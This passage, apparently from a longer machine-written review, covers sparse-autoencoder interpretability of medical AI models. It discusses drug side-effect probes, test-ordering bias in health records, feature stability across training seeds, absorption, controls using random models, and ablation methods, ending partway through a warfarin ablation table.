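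Models trained on text can learn pharmacology more directly, because people have written down what drugs do. Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) tested this with a general model, Gemma-2-9b-it, in *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*. They gave the model only the names of drugs and converted its hidden states into features using a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 entries. When a name had several tokens, they kept each feature's highest strength across those tokens. They then used a logistic regression, with a penalty that set most feature weights to zero, to predict whether the drug causes a particular harm.

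Their labels came from a published reference set of 399 drug-harm pairs, 165 with evidence that the drug causes the harm and 234 without. With features from layer 9, the AUC was 0.957 for acute kidney injury, 0.902 for acute liver injury, 0.954 for heart attack and 0.963 for upper digestive tract bleeding. Shuffled labels rarely did as well. When the researchers asked the model directly whether a drug causes a harm, it did significantly worse on every outcome except liver injury. A small neural network trained on the original hidden states did about as well as the features.

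The model evidently holds a good deal of information about known side effects, but it is less clear how much of it concerns individual drugs. Drugs of the same class often share side effects and name endings. For example, lisinopril, enalapril and captopril are all blood-pressure drugs that can harm the kidneys. The study used ordinary cross-validation, which can put some of these drugs in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier may succeed by recognising the class. Keeping each class entirely in one set would test whether the features also work for an unfamiliar class of drug.

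The individual features are harder to defend than the overall score. The researchers judged only 46.6% of the features that the classifier kept to be related to science. One of the features for kidney injury was labeled "references to footwear or ankle attributes". They speculate that it reflects conditions that affect mobility or circulation, but a chance match or a wrong label seems at least as likely. With about 100 drug-harm pairs per outcome and 131,072 features, some unrelated feature will almost always separate a few drugs by accident. The label came from Neuronpedia, so it may be as unreliable as the "vehicle maintenance" label for heart-valve surgery.

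A model trained on clinical notes gives a different view of drugs. *Terviseandmetel treenitud keelemudelist kontseptsioonide eraldamine* (Pauklin, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, studied a GPT-2 model that the university's health informatics group had adapted to Estonian health records. To avoid handling sensitive data, Pauklin trained the autoencoders on 100,000 synthetic record entries generated by the model.

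Pauklin trained three dictionaries on the hidden states of a 12-layer model. The sixth-layer dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 51.7% were ever active. The two last-layer dictionaries had 12,288 features (66.1% ever active) and 49,152 features (28.5% ever active). The sixth-layer dictionary had the lowest reconstruction error, but its features were more abstract and harder to interpret. Hidden states can also differ in size between layers, so raw errors aren't directly comparable across them. Quadrupling the last-layer dictionary barely changed the error (5.58 against 5.66). Pauklin therefore chose the smaller last-layer dictionary and read its features by hand.

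One feature responded to the names of different drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs have their use in common, so the feature isn't evidence that the model represents how any of them works. Another responded to favourable assessments of treatment. A third responded most strongly to words for family members and moderately to the illnesses attributed to them. A note might mention breast cancer because the patient's mother had it, and a diagnosis feature that ignored whose disease it was would misclassify the patient. Pauklin didn't test whether any diagnosis features made this mistake. Because the text was synthetic, Pauklin couldn't compare any of the features described here with real patients.

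### A laboratory value, its range and the decision to test

A feature that responds to LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5 could track the troponin value itself, its range (the top fifth), or a doctor's decision to order the test at that moment.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined whether the order for a laboratory test predicts survival, without using the test's result. They studied 669,452 patients seen in 2005 and 2006 at two large Boston hospitals, neither of them the source of MIMIC. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having the test predicted survival three years later for 233 of 272 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were less likely to survive in 211 of these cases and more likely to survive in the other 22, which included cholesterol tests ordered at routine check-ups.

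The researchers then compared the result of a test with its timing. The white blood cell count shows the effect most clearly.

| Result | Circumstances of the test | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Taken at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | Taken at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | Taken at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
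| High | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood test at 4 am, or repeat one within a day, unless they are worried about the patient. In one study, timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either improved predictions. The models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time, so the study doesn't show that results matter less than timing in a full record. Some test results also vary naturally over the day, so a small part of the timing effect may be biological.

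FlatASCEND has no token for the hour of the day, but it receives the time between events. In the Boston study, the interval since the previous test of the same type was the best single predictor for 76 of 210 tests, while the result was best for 56. An event model can therefore learn a lot about which patients worried their doctors. The number of tokens also carries this information. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that surgical patients with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones.

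Later studies have tested how well models can predict outcomes from clinicians' decisions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million US hospital admissions, using patient details available at admission and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day. A charge shows that a patient had a troponin test but not the result. The AUC was 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.71 for readmission, compared with 0.95 and 0.77 for a published model with access to full records. The two studies used different hospitals and patients, so the gap is only a rough measure of what test results add. Still, most of the predictive power was available without any test results.

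Two studies show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, researchers gave a hospital early-warning model a yes/no marker for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, and its AUC rose from 0.831 to 0.849. *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* reports that, seven days after surgery, the odds that doctors had ordered a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, were six times as high in patients who developed an infection as in other patients. A feature that activates on any C-reactive protein token, whatever the test result, would therefore partly predict infection.

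Researchers could therefore check feature 2187 by comparing its strength on troponin tokens from all five fifths. It represents the order if it is nearly as strong on the lowest fifth as on the highest, and the range if it is active only on the highest. Sainsbury and colleagues don't report its strength on the other fifths.

The range has its own weakness, because the top fifth starts at a higher value in a hospital that tests only patients with suspected heart attacks than in one that tests everyone. The researchers avoided this shift by keeping the MIMIC-IV boundaries when they applied the model to eICU, but the token would have a different meaning in a model trained on another hospital's fifths.

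Feature 658 combines a high white cell count with antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors. This pattern can indicate sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but steroids and surgery also raise the white cell count, and doctors start antibiotics when they suspect an infection, often before a culture confirms it. The feature therefore shows only that the record contains a high count and the usual response to a suspected infection. Deciding whether the patient had an infection would require culture results, for which FlatASCEND has no tokens.

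### Why one hospital's data can't separate the result from the order

Comparing the five fifths of a test's results works only for patients who had the test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) argues that a single data set can't fully separate the information in a result from the information in the decision to order the test. This happens when doctors' decisions depend on the quantity the test measures, because its values are unknown in untested patients, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

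A small example shows why. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients for troponin. Of the 100 with a high result, 20% die, and of the 100 with a normal result, 5% die. Among the 800 untested patients, 8% die. These figures fit two quite different situations:

- No untested patient had high troponin. Among patients with normal troponin, 5% of the tested and 8% of the untested then die, so the order carries information beyond the result.
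- Among the untested, 160 had high troponin and 20% of them died, while 5% of the other 640 died. That makes 32 + 32 = 64 deaths, which is again 8% of 800. The order then adds nothing once the troponin level is known.

The hospital's records are identical in both cases, and a feature's strength depends only on those records, so no analysis of the feature can tell the cases apart. Data in which testing doesn't depend on clinical suspicion would help, for example from a ward that runs the same blood tests on every patient each morning.

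A related problem is that doctors order some tests because they already suspect a diagnosis. Leaving a gap between the tests and the outcome can reduce it. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, predicted new diagnoses within two years from 39 routine tests in 3,905 patients with myeloma or ovarian cancer. Some tests might have been part of the work-up for the diagnosis, so they repeated the evaluation excluding events in the first 90 days. The AUC for death hardly changed (0.697 and 0.696), but the AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Part of the infection result therefore probably came from tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected an infection. The gap can't remove every effect of test ordering, since a doctor may watch a frail patient closely for years.

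### Syndromes, and categories unlike ICD

Researchers have also looked for features that correspond to whole diseases. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes dictionaries for a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV events. A language model named the features. The study has three main findings about them:

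- The features form an ontology, or system of categories, distinct from ICD.
- The features are organised by how common they are.
- Some single features are candidate matches for known syndromes, which are groups of findings that tend to occur together.

The difference from ICD is unsurprising, because ICD groups diseases partly by organ system and partly by cause, while an event model learns from which events occur together and in what order. Heart failure and kidney failure are in different ICD chapters, but they often occur in the same patients and involve overlapping drugs and tests, so a model could reasonably represent them with shared features.

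The autoencoder's tendency to learn combined features could also explain the syndrome features. The findings in a syndrome occur together, so the autoencoder could produce a syndrome feature even if the model doesn't treat the syndrome as a unit. The researchers trace how syndrome features build on simpler features in earlier layers and report measurable effects when they replace activations.

They also found that features align with diagnoses from held-out ICD codes. This is useful evidence that the features relate to something outside the model, but coders' decisions are an imperfect standard for judging a system that supposedly differs from theirs. If a feature and a code conflict for a patient, either may be wrong.

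Some evidence suggests that the codes are often at fault. In *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, Yin, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models to estimate the probability of each of 200 groups of ICD codes for 894,154 outpatient visits in the US veterans' health system. These estimates predicted death or rehospitalisation within 90 days better than the human-assigned codes did. After reviewing records, the researchers also judged the predicted ICD chapters to be more accurate than the assigned ones. The comparison favours the models somewhat, since a probability contains more information than a yes/no code. Categories that depart from ICD may therefore describe patients better, but the departure alone isn't evidence that they do.

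### Features across scans, reports and laboratory results

The most extensive test of features against later disease is *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. Three existing models converted the scans, the radiology reports and the laboratory results into lists of numbers. The researchers then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each type of data, on data from 14,652 patients at one site. The autoencoders produced 343 image features, 3,315 report features and 627 laboratory features.

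For each of these 4,285 features, they tested whether patients with stronger activation were more likely to receive each of 141 diagnoses one to four years after the scan. Because this required 604,185 tests, they accepted only p-values below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. They found 4,463 associations involving 397 features. Without changing the models or dictionaries, they reproduced 69.3% of the associations in other patients from the original site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, they reproduced 54.7% of the associations from reports and images.

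Reproducing an association doesn't explain it. Fluid in the abdomen, for example, may predict liver cancer only because cirrhosis causes both. The researchers adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol, smoking and ten related features from the other types of data. Their method predicts both the feature and the diagnosis from these variables and tests whether the parts it couldn't predict are still related. Only 1,198 associations (26.8%) remained after this adjustment. Of the 68 associations for the abdominal fluid feature, 54 disappeared, while six of the cirrhosis feature's nine associations with liver disease remained.

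Features with similar names can have different meanings. The researchers named one laboratory feature "azotemia", a build-up of nitrogen waste in the blood, and another "impaired renal function". Both names suggest failing kidneys, but the azotemia feature was associated with 76 diagnoses across every disease group, while the other was associated with seven, all kidney diseases. A high urea level can also come from dehydration or bleeding, so the azotemia feature may partly measure how ill a patient is in general.

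The feature with the most associations has no satisfactory name. It comes from the scans, relates to the liver and bile ducts, and predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, with 52 of these associations remaining after adjustment. It correlates with previous gallbladder removal, but neither this nor cirrhosis explained its associations. The researchers suggest that the image model may have learned an unrecognised sign of disease. The feature could equally be a mixture of known findings that the autoencoder failed to separate, which the researchers say is possible for some of their features.

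The decision to test affects this study too. Two laboratory features that describe abnormal electrical activity in the heart predicted later heart problems, but the adjusted associations didn't reproduce consistently. The researchers acknowledge that both features may reflect doctors ordering a heart tracing because they already suspected heart disease. The adjustment doesn't include whether a test took place, so the same could be true of other laboratory features. The researchers left laboratory features out of the analysis at the third site, where fewer than a third of patients had any laboratory result on record.

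The researchers also compared the features with published markers. An AI agent searched 342,647 papers on 21 of the outcomes and identified 411 markers that the researchers could measure in their data. Adding ten features per outcome to these markers raised the average AUC on new patients from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis (0.673 to 0.706), and there was none for dementia.

All of these results use diagnosis codes as outcomes. If a patient already had heart failure at the time of the scan and a doctor recorded it two years later, the feature would appear to predict a disease that it had only detected. Coding habits also differ between hospitals. Of the 32 associations for the metastatic cancer feature, 26 reproduced at the second site but none at the third. The researchers attribute this to differences in coding, since cancer is unlikely to have such different consequences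 in another state.

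## Checking that a feature is stable and not produced by the method

*Glyph* found associations that held up in new patients, but it used the same dictionaries throughout. Another training run might not produce the same features, so researchers retrain the dictionary to test whether they are stable. A sparse autoencoder can also find tidy, nameable features in a model that has learned nothing about medicine. To check for this, researchers train a dictionary on a model with random weights.

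### The retraining test

Researchers train the dictionary several times on the same hidden states, changing only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so feature 2187 in one run is unrelated to feature 2187 in the next. To match features between two runs, researchers compute the cosine between every direction in one run and every direction in the other. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and it equals the dot product when the directions have length one. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, and researchers count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

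Suppose run A learned a sedation feature and a high-troponin feature, and run B learned two unnamed features, X and Y. The table gives the cosine similarity between each feature from run A and each feature from run B.

| | X (0.28, 0.96) | Y (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation (1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| High troponin (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Pairing sedation with Y and high troponin with X gives an average cosine of 0.78, against 0.54 for the other pairing. Only the high troponin pair passes the 0.7 threshold, so the match rate is 50%. Some studies let several features share a partner. X and Y then both count as matched, since each has a cosine above 0.7 with high troponin, and the match rate is 100% measured from run B but still 50% measured from run A.

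In a hidden state with 384 entries, a match at a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, even though it allows the two directions to be 46 degrees apart. The best match among 3,072 random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.2.

### How many features come back

Sainsbury and colleagues ran this test with three seeds on the INSPECT version of FlatASCEND.

| | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Final output |
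|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features matched at 0.7 | 42.3% | 24.1% | 21.0% | 19.8% |
| Average cosine of matched features | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Fewer than half of the features reappeared from one run to another, even at the input, where the dictionary reconstructs the hidden states almost perfectly. The model's design probably explains part of this. The input vector for a laboratory result is the sum of two parts, so one run can represent it with a single feature and another with two, and both reconstructions are exact.

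Sainsbury and colleagues compare their 21% at layer 6 with a result for general language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that FlatASCEND scored lower because the model is small and has a narrow vocabulary. Size is a poor explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models and smaller dictionaries, including 42% in Pythia-160M with 32,768 features.

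Short training is a more likely cause. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rises with training time, and each FlatASCEND run used only 160,000 records, or about eight passes over the 19,000 INSPECT patients. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, at a stricter threshold of 0.9, dictionaries of 16,384 features overlapped by 19.8% after training on about 200 million activations, but by only 0.004% after repeated training on a sample of 12,288.

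More training doesn't eliminate unstable features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, a small general language model, and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The share of unstable features fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%.

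Stability also depends on the number of active features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports rates of only 1.1% to 3.9% at a threshold of 0.7, counting two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour. This rule may explain some of the low rates, but Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features whether they required one-to-one matches or let features share a partner.

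A match rate depends on the training set-up as much as on the model, so FlatASCEND's 21% might rise considerably with longer runs. That figure also comes from the INSPECT dictionaries, whereas features 2187, 696, 658 and 60 belong to the MIMIC-IV dictionary. Sainsbury and colleagues don't report whether any of these four reappeared.

### Why a broad direction can be stable when single features are not

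Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much better agreement between dictionaries for whole ICD chapters. They had studied the medical model II-Medical-8B with a dictionary from its parent model, Qwen3-8B-Base. As a check, they trained a new dictionary of 65,536 features on the medical model. The new dictionary explained 97.4% of the variance. They then used each dictionary to build a direction for each of the 17 chapters. The two directions for each chapter had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 (range 0.784 to 0.865).

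These chapter directions are sums over many features. If z is the list of feature strengths for a note and W_dec is the table of feature directions, then

v = W_dec × (mean z inside the chapter − mean z outside it)

Multiplying each feature's strength by its direction and adding the results gives the reconstructed hidden state, apart from a constant that cancels here. The formula therefore equals the average reconstruction inside the chapter minus the average outside it. Two dictionaries that both reconstruct the hidden states well must give nearly the same answer, even if they share no features.

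For example, suppose that respiratory notes differ from other notes by (5, 5, 2) on average, and that two runs learned the following features.

| Run A: direction | Run A: strength | Run B: direction | Run B: strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 5 | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 6 |

The highest cosine between a feature in run A and one in run B is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Both sets of features still add up to (5, 5, 2), and the chapter directions are identical.

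The agreement of 0.835 is good evidence that the chapter directions are in the model's hidden states and don't depend on one dictionary. It is stronger evidence than agreement between two seeds would be, since the two dictionaries were trained on different models. But it is not a reason to trust the individual features, because the plain difference of means, which needs no dictionary, would be just as stable.

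The limit on active features should in principle make a sparse autoencoder favor one set of directions over another. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can fail, using artificial hidden states with 32 entries generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane but divided it into different directions, so a learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

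The GPT-2 dictionaries behaved similarly. The unstable features of one run spanned roughly the same region as those of other runs, but the individual directions differed. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature. Unstable features were active less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%) and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction. If clinical dictionaries are similar, features for common findings will be more reliable than features for rare ones.

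### What it means to quote "feature 2187"

If a clinical paper reports that "feature 2187 predicts death", another laboratory can check the claim only with the same dictionary weights. The claim is more useful if the paper also publishes the feature's direction, the tokens that activate it, and the share of retrained dictionaries that contain a matching feature.

Three runs give only a crude estimate of that share. A feature that reappears in half of all runs has a 25% chance of turning up in both of the other two, and would then look completely stable. FlatASCEND's dictionaries are small, so training twenty more would take little compute. For large models, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* offers an alternative to repeated training, using six statistics from a single run to predict which features are stable, with an AUC of 0.869.

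The runs must start from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google had used one seed for all the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which may have inflated the matches an earlier study found between layers. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, dictionaries that shared a starting point overlapped by 30.0%, while those trained from different seeds overlapped by 19.8%.

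Two features whose directions match may still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have the same effect on the output when removed.

A stable feature can still have the wrong name. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies up to October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write of features that "recurrence alone does not validate their meaning". For example, a feature for a discharge template would probably recur in every run, whether or not it was named correctly.

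Unstable features can also have descriptions that score well. Paulo and Belrose report a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on held-out passages, but the feature matched to it in the other run responded to short strings inside longer words, and their similarity was 0.10. If one run's clinical dictionary has no delirium feature, another run's might still have one.

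### One finding across many features

A stable, well-named feature can still cover only part of a finding, because a dictionary can divide one finding among several features (splitting). Pneumonia, for instance, might have separate features for a shadow on the chest X-ray, a cough with sputum, and an infection caught on a ventilator. Anyone who follows only one of these will underestimate how often the model represents pneumonia. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that researchers who remove only one may underestimate how much the model relies on the finding.

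*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations*, a 2026 study of models that link medical images to text, measures this problem with a Concept Fragmentation Score. The score is the effective number of features a dictionary uses for each clinical concept, which gives less weight to minor contributors. By one common formula, 1 / Σp², four features with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 1.9 features.

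The researchers' training method, HARP, trains the features of the whole image to agree with medical concepts taken from the radiologist's report. On held-out chest X-rays from MIMIC, a comparison dictionary used the equivalent of 76.9 features per concept, and HARP reduced this to 22.3 without making the reconstruction worse. The HARP dictionary also used fewer features per concept on three other X-ray collections. However, 22 features per finding is still a lot for a clinician to review. Because HARP trains the features towards a medical vocabulary, its tidier concepts are also weaker evidence of how the model itself organises findings.

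Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature should cover, is harder to notice because the general feature does not activate on those cases. Suppose a hidden state has separate entries for kidney failure and dialysis, and every patient on dialysis has kidney failure. The dialysis feature may then also represent kidney failure, leaving the kidney failure feature inactive for those patients.

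| Patient | Hidden state | Features without absorption | Features with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, no dialysis | (1, 0) | kidney failure 1 | kidney failure 1 |
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | (1, 1) | kidney failure 1, dialysis 1 | dialysis 1.41 |

With absorption, the dialysis direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), which includes kidney failure. Both versions reconstruct the two patients exactly, but the total strength for the dialysis patient falls from 2 to 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this for any pair of features in which the narrow one occurs only when the broad one does. The penalty falls as the narrow feature absorbs more of the broad one, while the reconstruction remains perfect. In a TopK autoencoder, full absorption frees one of the K places.

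A researcher who used the kidney failure feature to find patients would miss everyone on dialysis, whose kidneys are in the worst condition. The name "kidney failure" would fit every passage where the feature was active, and retraining might well produce the same absorbed feature each time.

### Features that stay silent

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, where a feature often fails to respond to cases its name covers. For example, a feature named "shortness of breath" might respond to that phrase but not to "SOB" or "dyspnoea on exertion". Patients at a hospital whose doctors prefer the abbreviation would then seem to have fewer breathing problems than they do.

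A feature named for breathlessness may stay inactive on some passages that mention it. The usual naming score rarely detects this, because few randomly chosen inactive passages mention breathlessness. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) designed a test that doesn't depend on a feature's name. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and measured the share of the new passages that also activated it.

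They applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features. Among 1,347 features with a naming score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To rule out bad test passages, they asked people to compare the passages that had failed to activate their features with the original ones. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

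About 6% of well-named features were therefore unreliable in this way, but the figure could be higher for a clinical dictionary. The researchers left out features that had too few examples in two million tokens or that didn't respond to shortened passages. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features remained, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. To repeat the test on hospital notes, researchers would have to show real passages to the model that writes the new ones, so they would probably need to run that model inside the hospital.

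### What a dictionary can fail to recover

Researchers can count how many true features a dictionary has found only with artificial data, where they know those features in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated hidden states with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real text. Four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three kinds only 7% to 9%, and nearly all of these were the most common ones.

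FlatASCEND's high explained variance therefore does not guarantee that its dictionaries found the model's real features. Any features they missed would tend to represent unusual diagnoses, such as rare blood disorders, because these appear in hospital records much less often than sodium or white cell counts.

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four reasons why a dictionary may fail to recover a concept:

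- The concept doesn't fit a single direction. Severity of illness, for example, may follow a curve or need several dimensions.
- The rule for active features doesn't suit the data. In one artificial test that they cite, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features with K at 20 and 23.4% with K at 50.
- The training data contain too few examples of the concept.
- The encoder estimates the strengths inaccurately, although the right directions are in the dictionary.

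Each cause needs a different remedy. Data from more patients would help with a rare disease, but not with a concept that needs several dimensions. The survey recommends varying one suspected cause at a time and reporting reconstruction, recovery and the effect on the model's behaviour as separate results.

### Training a dictionary on an untrained model

All of these tests compare dictionaries for trained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked how good a dictionary looks when the model has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of general language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They randomised all the weights in one version and kept the learned input vectors and output weights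 in another. They then trained TopK dictionaries on each version and had a language model name 100 features from each.

For the largest model, the naming scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers gave every token fresh random noise as input, the scores fell to about the level of guessing, so the scoring procedure itself worked. They suggest the overlap may occur because text already consists of sparse, meaningful units, and a random network passes this structure on. A feature for the word "insulin" can therefore get an accurate name whether or not the model has learned anything about insulin. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, so naming scores might distinguish a trained FlatASCEND from a random copy better than they did for the largest model.

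Two other measures did separate trained models from random ones. The first is the range of tokens a feature responds to. In the trained Pythia models, this range was wider in later layers, while features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. This gives some support to Sainsbury and colleagues, who interpret a similar rise in FlatASCEND as learned. It isn't conclusive, because Heap and colleagues counted only the strongest activations and Pythia has a far larger vocabulary than FlatASCEND. The second measure is stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, almost no features were stable, although the naming scores could still be high.

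Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They fixed either the feature directions or the encoder weights at random values, or kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted dictionaries had a naming score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with single features.

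A clinical study should therefore train a second dictionary on an untrained copy of its own model, using the same patients, dictionary size and number of active features. This is a control for features, as shuffled labels are for probes. For an event model, it would be best to use two copies, one that keeps the learned input vectors, which in FlatASCEND already separate a test from its level, and one that randomises those too. The researchers would then name the features of all three models by the same procedure, mix them, and show them to clinicians who don't know which model each came from.

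Comparing the trained model with untrained copies could change how researchers interpret a feature such as 696, which combines benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol. If the untrained copies also yield a feature for all three, the combination comes from the drug charts and the autoencoder. If only the trained model yields one, and does so with most seeds, the model has probably learned to represent the combination.

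## Testing whether the model uses a feature

A feature can have no effect on the model's predictions even if it recurs in every dictionary, has an accurate name and is missing from an untrained copy of the model. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature while the model is running and measure what happens to the output.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the hidden state. Steering adds a direction to the hidden state or holds a feature at a chosen strength, the latter also called clamping. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second output moves towards the first.

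In the earlier example with four patients, the risk of death is σ(2h₁ − 1), where h₁, the first entry of the hidden state, represents high troponin and the second entry represents warfarin. Patient D has the hidden state (0, 0) and a risk of 27%. Steering D along the warfarin direction (0, 1) leaves the risk at 27%, while steering along the troponin direction (1, 0) raises it to 73%. Copying the first entry from patient A, who has high troponin, into D's hidden state also raises the risk to 73%.

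Results from a real network are harder to interpret. An ablation may change nothing because the same information is stored elsewhere. For example, removing a high troponin result at the troponin token may not change the output if the model has already copied that information to later tokens. Steering can make an unused feature look important, since a strong enough push along almost any direction will change the output. An effect is weak evidence that the model uses a feature unless changes of the same size to random directions or features produce a clearly smaller effect.

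### Why swapping in the reconstruction adds noise

The simplest way to ablate a feature is to encode the hidden state, set the feature's strength to zero, decode, and put the result back into the model. Let ĥ be the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state h, and ε = h − ĥ the part it misses. If feature i has strength z_i and direction d_i, the model then continues with

h_reconstruct = ĥ − z_i d_i = h − ε − z_i d_i

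The researcher wanted to remove only z_i d_i but has also removed ε, and this happens at every token, even where feature i is inactive. In the middle of the MIMIC-IV version of FlatASCEND, ε accounts for 10.5% of the variance. If the 16 active features shared the other 89.5% equally, each would account for about 5.6%, so the accidental change would be larger than the intended one.

The delta form adds only the difference between two reconstructions, one with the change and one without it:

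h_delta = h + (b_dec + Σ m_j z_j d_j) − (b_dec + Σ z_j d_j) = h − Σ (1 − m_j) z_j d_j

Here m_j is 0 for an ablated feature and 1 for every other. The constants and all the features with m_j = 1 cancel. The error ε does not appear in the formula. If no feature is ablated, the model continues with h unchanged.

The earlier worked example had h = (3, 0.5, 1) and the reconstruction (3, 0.66, 0.88). Ablating the sedation feature, which contributed (3, 0, 0), gives (0, 0.66, 0.88) with the first method. This raises the troponin entry and lowers the white cell entry, although the ablation was not meant to change either. The delta form gives (0, 0.5, 1).

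Sainsbury and colleagues found that the delta form reduced the noise in FlatASCEND from ±0.43 to ±0.005 in odds-ratio units. The remaining noise can't be reconstruction error, so it presumably comes from randomly sampling the model's continuations. Wu and colleagues subtracted single features in the same way in 2024, although Sainsbury and colleagues present the delta form as new.

With the delta form, whatever the dictionary missed stays in the hidden state, so any part of a concept that is in ε remains after the ablation. A null result can then mean either that the model doesn't use the concept or that the ablation removed only some of it.

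### The warfarin experiment

Sainsbury and colleagues used the delta form to test whether FlatASCEND's response to warfarin depends on its features for slow clotting. Warfarin raises INR, and the model had reproduced this effect better than any other drug effect of its kind. INR rose more in continuations after a warfarin token than in comparison continuations, with a difference in differences of +0.052.

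They selected the features that responded most to INR results in the top two fifths and ablated them. They then repeated the warfarin test on 200 patients, with 200 sampled continuations in each arm. If these features carry the link between warfarin and INR, ablating them should shrink the warfarin effect, giving a negative change. For comparison, they ablated 10 to 20 random feature sets of the same size.

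They ran four versions. One used the full reconstruction at layer 6, and two used the delta form, one at layer 6 and the other at the final output. The fourth also used the final output, but scaled the features down in proportion to a factor of 5 instead of setting them to zero.

| Condition | Change with INR features | Average change with random features | Range with random features | Size relative to random average |
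|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 | 3.1 times |
| Layer 6, delta | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 | opposite sign |
| Final output, delta | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 | 1.8 times |
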